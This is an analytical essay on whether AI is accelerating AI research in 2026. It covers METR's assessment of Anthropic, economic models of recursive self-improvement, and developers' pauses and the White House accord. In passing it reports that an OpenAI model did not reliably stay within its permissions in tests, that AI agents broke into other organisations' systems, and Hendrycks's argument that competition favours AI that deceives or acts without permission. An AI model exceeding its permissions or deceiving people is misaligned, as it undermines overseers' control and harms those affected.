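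### Anthropic's own estimates

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate work by other copies of Claude, the reported share is too high.

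Todd extrapolated from these data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August values gives similar dates, reaching half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. But this line assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first.

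The share is also a poor measure of speed. If agents lead the quarter of the work that was never delaying the next model, the share could rise a long way before progress gets any faster. AI can also speed up research while people lead all of it, and METR's interviews suggest this is mostly what has happened so far.

Anthropic has also published direct estimates of how much its AI research has accelerated, using a doubling of the earlier pace as a benchmark. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said the pace had less than doubled. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

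METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes warnings tied to research accelerating greatly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

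Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the September system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

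These estimates use much the same index, so a flaw in how it measures progress would affect them all. It also isn't clear that AI alone has doubled the pace. With METR's own figures, the total acceleration is close to 2x, but AI's contribution is about 1.6x.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded the day METR published. His statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts many of METR's conclusions but adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included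 the measures of algorithmic progress that METR had to leave out.

### Success on real tasks

Naam has raised a more basic objection, that benchmarks are weak evidence about real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he argued that OpenAI's models were making hardly any progress on the company's real research tasks. He returned to the subject in November, after OpenAI published a longer data series and Google released similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

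Naam uses a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months, and 29 points a year to a doubling about every two months. By this method, models should by now succeed at tasks that take people many hours.

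Time horizons are far shorter when based on the companies' own data. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons based on the index are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full tenfold difference applied, benchmarks would overstate the horizons by a factor of three or four.

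A large speed-up is possible even with a short horizon. A researcher who can hand over dozens of 16-minute tasks a day and check the results quickly may get much more done, even though no agent could run a project alone. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly works as an assistant. Naam's evidence is stronger against forecasts that agents will soon replace researchers altogether than against a large speed-up.

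Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, its index may have accelerated without its agents becoming much better at unsupervised research. Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers, which is usually easier than going first. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models partly supports this, although the lower estimate has other explanations.

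METR's assessment weakens the case that nothing unusual has happened, mainly because it adds data on unreleased models that Naam didn't have in September. METR's later evaluations of public models also weaken it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from 20 November, that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly but getting harder to measure. This difficulty supports Naam's argument for using companies' data on real work.

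### What is known about other developers

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The estimate that includes all developers' models doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has accelerated too, because METR used their models to help estimate Anthropic's trend. Outsiders can track other developers' public models, but Anthropic's case shows that public models don't always reflect recent progress.

OpenAI publishes more than Anthropic about how often its agents succeed on real tasks of different lengths, and Naam praises it for this. But success rates don't show how much sooner the next model arrives. OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a goal, not a measurement. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they examined how well the company monitors its agents, not how fast its research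 moves.

OpenAI's data show what agents can do on real work but not how much they speed up the company, while METR's assessment estimates Anthropic's speed-up but includes no comparable data on real tasks. Outsiders would need both kinds of data from each company to learn whether rivals are accelerating together. Each company has a commercial reason to withhold some of it, because knowing what made one developer faster could help the others catch up.

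## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. AI could double the speed of research just once, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Economists use growth models to tell these cases apart. They suppose that a developer's chips and staff stay the same while its software improves, so any acceleration must come from the software feedback loop. If progress still speeds up, they call the acceleration self-sustaining.

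### The law of motion

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones used for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research output, the work that people and AI systems get done in a given time. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice the research brings twice the progress. At λ = 0.7, people and machines working at the same time partly repeat each other's work, and twice the research makes progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate

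g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

At β = 0.5, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, unless research output rises too.

When people do all the research, R grows only as fast as firms can hire. When AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more copies, so R grows along with A. Suppose each doubling of A doubles R. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling then multiplies A's growth rate by 1.62/1.41, a rise of 15%, so growth keeps accelerating. With λ = 0.4, the copies duplicate more of each other's work, and A's growth rate falls by 7% with each doubling, although the number of copies keeps growing.

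### Returns to research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reduces the question to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. In the example above, r is λ/β, which is 1.4 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the other.

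They illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run two systems. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires. Real systems would run into physical limits first.

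If we ignore duplicated effort, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and the fifth takes 100 days. At r = 3, the fifth takes less than five days. Progress can still start fast when r is below one. At r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly similar to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together.

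Comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew gives some idea of r. Eth and Davidson conclude that software probably improved faster, which would put r above one. Their test applies once AI can do every task in AI research.

### Enough copies and enough tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring research by a single quantity. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

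His model therefore divides research into many tasks and follows two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can handle, so it determines how many AI workers the chips can run. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can handle at all. People do the remaining tasks, and research needs all of them. Acceleration sustains itself only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

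A 1% rise in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without adding any workers, so research can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks instantly. At σ = 0, the human staff can move to the other 10% and complete at most ten times as much research as before. At Tadepalli's preferred value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times, and it rises only when AI takes over more tasks.

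Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives an efficiency return and a capability return, and both must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by comparing growth rates. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

At that value, a doubling of all past research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep growth steady. By the formula for doubling times, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last. Software would have to improve about 40,000-fold before the doubling time halved, and duplicated effort would slow the acceleration further. The result would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth for years. However, the 95% interval for the value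 runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the low end, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long as the last, and at the high end, each takes about a third less time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency growth. Tadepalli averages four estimates of it, giving half the weight to the one based on the price of running models and a sixth to each of the others. The last column of the table below divides each estimate by his figure for staff growth.

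| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image recognition to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

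The low figure comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. They found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. This casts doubt on the theory that progress can continue on a fixed stock of chips, where training runs can't keep growing.

To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The median in his simulations is only 2.01, because his central values for task lengths and for σ lie towards the favourable end of their ranges. The central estimate of task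 lengths depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If horizons grow more slowly on companies' real work than on benchmarks, as Naam found at OpenAI, the true return is lower.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

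The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments or for training new models. Tadepalli mentions a broader measure of research input that includes experiments and grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. With that measure, the efficiency return falls to 0.80 and the model no longer produces acceleration. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research. If an AI became better than any person at choosing what to study, the model would treat this only as getting more work out of the same chips.

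### Can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher usually has to test a new idea for training models, and testing takes chips. If a developer had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Or they might choose and design their experiments so well that they needed fewer.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses developers' past spending on researchers and compute to estimate the elasticity of substitution between them. This is the percentage by which a firm increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above one, more research labor can keep making up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below one, compute caps research, however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration would then require ideas to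 get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of calculations, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and compute were good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a firm could run on models as large as its leading ones, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

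In a simplified example, the same records support both answers. A firm spends $1 million on researchers and $1 million on compute, enough for ten large experiments. Some years later, a calculation costs half as much, but the firm's models are ten times as large, so each experiment costs five times as much. The firm still spends $1 million on researchers but now spends $5 million on compute for ten experiments.

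If compute is measured in calculations, its price halved and the firm bought ten times as much, so the firm seems to have switched readily to the cheaper input. The elasticity is ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3. If compute is measured in experiments, its price rose fivefold and the firm still bought ten experiments, as before, as if it couldn't do without them, which makes the elasticity zero. The accounts can't show which measure is right, because that depends on whether experiments have to grow with the model they are meant to improve.

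Both estimates are also fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. A value below one would make compute a bottleneck, though they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

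Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which Eth and Davidson see as a way around the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the leading models effectively larger. If experiments have to grow with those models, the firm can run no more of them than before. The bottleneck would ease, however, if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting a large model's behaviour from small experiments.

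### Limits to parallel research

The law of motion also implies that, at λ = 0.5, a million times as much research makes progress a thousand times as fast. A year's progress would then take less than nine hours, which is questionable because training a leading model takes months.

Trammell (2026), who heads the economics team at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that assuming more duplicated effort can't capture this problem, because the equation still allows arbitrarily fast progress. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

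In Trammell's model, useful research is limited by the scarcer of two things, research effort and the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining it. Better tools raise the second limit. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

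Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit in AI research. Many calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of one model have similar biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time.

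He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much each group achieves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by METR, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and METR varied the agents' budget instead of their number, so this is only weak evidence for Trammell's limit.

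### The present strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software feedback loop is now. Trammell, Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their work. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

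They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data, so doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48%. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile, each improvement leads to a little over half of another, so the process dies out.

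A loop of this strength still amplifies progress from other sources. If each improvement leads to a further improvement 0.56 times as large, steady growth in staff or compute eventually produces about 2.3 times as much software progress as it would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56)). Anthropic's measured acceleration is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

The conclusion depends on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But one estimate they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the present 9% would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to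 GPT-2. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually lead to self-sustaining acceleration, so his answer can be more favourable without contradicting theirs.

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon limit progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They think it is most likely in work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster. AI could then become much better at improving its own software without becoming equally useful to the rest of the economy.

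They also have a partial answer to the finding that most past improvements depended on larger training runs. Developers had more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. With a fixed stock of chips, developers might look for and find different methods.

Cunningham and colleagues also have an extended version of their model that includes the market's loop, in which revenue pays for compute, compute produces better models, and better models bring in more revenue. They have not yet estimated the loop's strength. If compute spending rises in proportion to revenue and chip prices stay the same, the part of the loop that runs through training compute has the same threshold, about 15% more revenue per index point. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, while its models were gaining about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each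 point raised revenue by 18%, just above the threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew at an annual rate of 4.7-fold, which implies at most 11% per point. Some of the growth must also have come from customers who adopted the technology late or switched from a rival, so the true values are lower.

### The slower loops through chips

The supply of chips limits how much compute revenue can buy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore compares the software loop with two loops that increase the supply of compute. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's estimates. Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for better software.

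| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | about 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

These are rough guesses about what happens once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The 50% figure for software is close to Tadepalli's 49%, but both draw on mostly the same studies of past efficiency, so their agreement adds little evidence.

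The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns diminish less. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings in the number of calculations a dollar buys. Forethought expects fewer in future, partly because AI would at first add thinking but not laboratory equipment, though it still expects more than one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots makes the gain more than a doubling, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

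Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because developers can record their own staff at work and test new software without leaving the computer. Chip design depends on skills that specialists pass on in person, mostly at other companies, and its experiments need laboratories. Chip production also needs capable robots. AI would continue the earlier work as it took over each new stage, so Forethought puts the chance that AI progress accelerates at about 75% once AI has taken over chip design too, and at about 90% once it also builds the chips.

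The chip production loop also depends much more on the demand premise than the software loop does, because someone has to pay for factories years before they produce anything. A developer could run the software loop on chips it already owns, even if its customers' spending stopped growing.

One of Forethought's scenarios combines a fast feedback loop with slow ones. Software rapidly becomes about a thousand times as efficient, and then new ideas run short. Growth continues through better and more numerous chips, rather slowly at first because of the delays in those loops, and eventually extremely fast.

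## Developers that tried to slow down in 2026

All these loops depend on developers continuing to invest. A developer could hold back its next model even when customers want it and the chips are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work for a time in 2026, which is some evidence on whether developers can choose to slow down despite competition.

### Can one company decline to compete?

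The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that one company holding back may change very little. In his main story, companies buy AI software to help their managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that automate more can decide and trade faster, so they win business from the rest and increasingly deal with one another. Their combined production slowly uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. If one company holds back, others take over its business. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the result hardly depends on who takes part. His argument is about companies acting alone, so a rule that binds all of them could still change the outcome.

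Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses evolution to reach a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variants that pass on their traits, and traits that affect how widely each variant spreads. AI meets these conditions because developers build many systems, base new ones on old ones and drop those that fail. If one firm's agents make purchases without asking permission and earn more than another firm's agents that ask each time, other firms will copy the first kind. Hendrycks fears that this process will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. But farmers have selected cattle for thousands of years and mostly produced tamer ones. Which traits spread depends on what buyers and laws reward, and Hendrycks proposes that developers cooperate to change those rewards.

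Katja Grace argues the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She points out that societies have declined or delayed many technologies that somebody could have profited from, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. She also doubts that AI development is an arms race. In an arms race, each side is safer with more weapons whatever the other does. But if a dangerous AI would kill its builder along with everyone else, the builder may do better to stop even if its rival continues.

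One of her examples also shows that such restraint can be brief. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, but at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975 they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The biologists were also a small profession, and little money yet depended on their research, while AI developers in 2026 had billions of dollars in revenue to lose.

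### Three developers racing for a prize

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines Grace's shared danger with Critch's competition. In his model, three developers start with AI that can do all the programming in AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it.

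A developer that spends x% of its compute on capability research finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

If the developer spends 50% of its compute on research, this takes 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% extends it only to 22.1 months. In this model, the speed of research grows with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute slows research by 29%. The developer's total compute also doubles every six months, which makes up for some of the lost time.

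To decide how fast to go, a developer compares the cost of another month's delay with the danger it avoids. Gan measures danger by a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If a common rule sets one research share for everybody, another month is worthwhile when it lowers H by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is what the developers lose by receiving their money a month later. A racing developer demands a much larger reduction:

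3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 points

The first term is three times the common rule's threshold because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term comes from the prize, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end. A month's lead raises a developer's odds against each of its two rivals by about 7.5%.

| Case | Share spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
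|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. By the formula above, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as under the common rule. The cautious developer removes only the danger from its own systems, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%.

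If every developer published all its findings immediately, the three would advance together and none could get ahead, which would end the race without a rule on speed. Each developer's research would also raise the danger at all three, so each would have to count all the danger its work adds. In the model, they then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Developers were also becoming more secretive in 2026, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed.

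### How far the results rest on assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the prize to be just sensitive enough to speed that they would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to go this fast, and what a common rule would then change, but it can't show that competition makes them go this fast.

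If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule's research share rises to 0.72%, which implies about 48 months instead of the main case's 69. The rule would then reduce the danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan attributes 44% of that difference to competition for the prize, compared with 65% in the main case, averaging over the order in which he removes the causes. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes half of all compute a stable choice. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though the researchers were not asked to assume development at full speed.

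The benefit of delay depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and the developers in the model wouldn't slow down even under a common rule. Gan (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The model also leaves out how revenue pays for chips. In the model, a developer's compute grows at the same rate however slowly it improves its AI, and its revenue doesn't affect its choice. In reality, a slower developer may lose customers and so afford fewer chips. Halving the research share could then delay it by more than four months and cost it more, which would make restraint harder than it is in the model.

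### From a dropped pledge to the White House accord

Anthropic began 2026 with a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the company made pausing depend on its rivals' progress.

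Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Delaying a release is weaker restraint than stopping research, because the developer can still use the model internally. In June, Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. OpenAI soon proposed an international body that could slow development, The Decoder reported.

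The summer's pauses followed security incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. In July, staff at leading developers signed a public letter asking for ways to "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers didn't want a pause yet, but wanted to be able to slow down later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt.

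On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for solving problems. According to TechSpot, the pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted this run on 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

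OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Six days later it was publicly asking for a slower race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination between developers, and Altman agreed. Altman said that safety rather than business pressure must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

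Later that month OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or mention of speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each developer would gain as much from hurrying as before. If audits led every developer in the model to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they would put the other 75% into capability research,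 and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. The model exaggerates this effect because it leaves no chips to serve customers, but real developers could still respond to safer systems by moving faster.

### The releases of October and November

Model releases showed no sign of slowing in the autumn. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. The four companies had released 32 earlier in the year, so the rate rose from about 0.8 a week to almost two. OpenAI's new models included GPT-6.2 Astra, released within about seven weeks of the news that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The count includes small models. Releases also reflect training from weeks or months before, so the effect of the pauses on later models may not appear until 2027.

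Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model. In its filing for the sale of its shares, dated 26 October, it said the delay was more than a month. On 30 November, Amodei said it was at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

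OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but they also want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing agreed capability thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would protect cautious developers from falling behind.

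OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss from the scaling formula. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4% has a perplexity of about 6.9, and a model that predicts better has a lower one. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering it, so OpenAI proposes using other tests as well.

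### Possible, brief or profitable

These pauses count against the strongest version of Critch's argument. Two leading rivals stopped valuable work though no law required it, and both survived. Competition can even reward caution. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but objects to the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which also pushes its rivals to go faster.

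The pauses were also brief. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At Anthropic's recent pace, which METR put at about twice the earlier one, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did before. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model. By Gan's formula, even a developer that stopped all capability research for the first six weeks of the race would finish only about 15 days late, because it would have more chips when it started. Stopping just before the end would delay it by nearly the full six weeks.

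Other developers did not appear to wait for those that had paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, shortly before OpenAI shelved its model, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Critch would expect this, because customers could get a new model from another developer.

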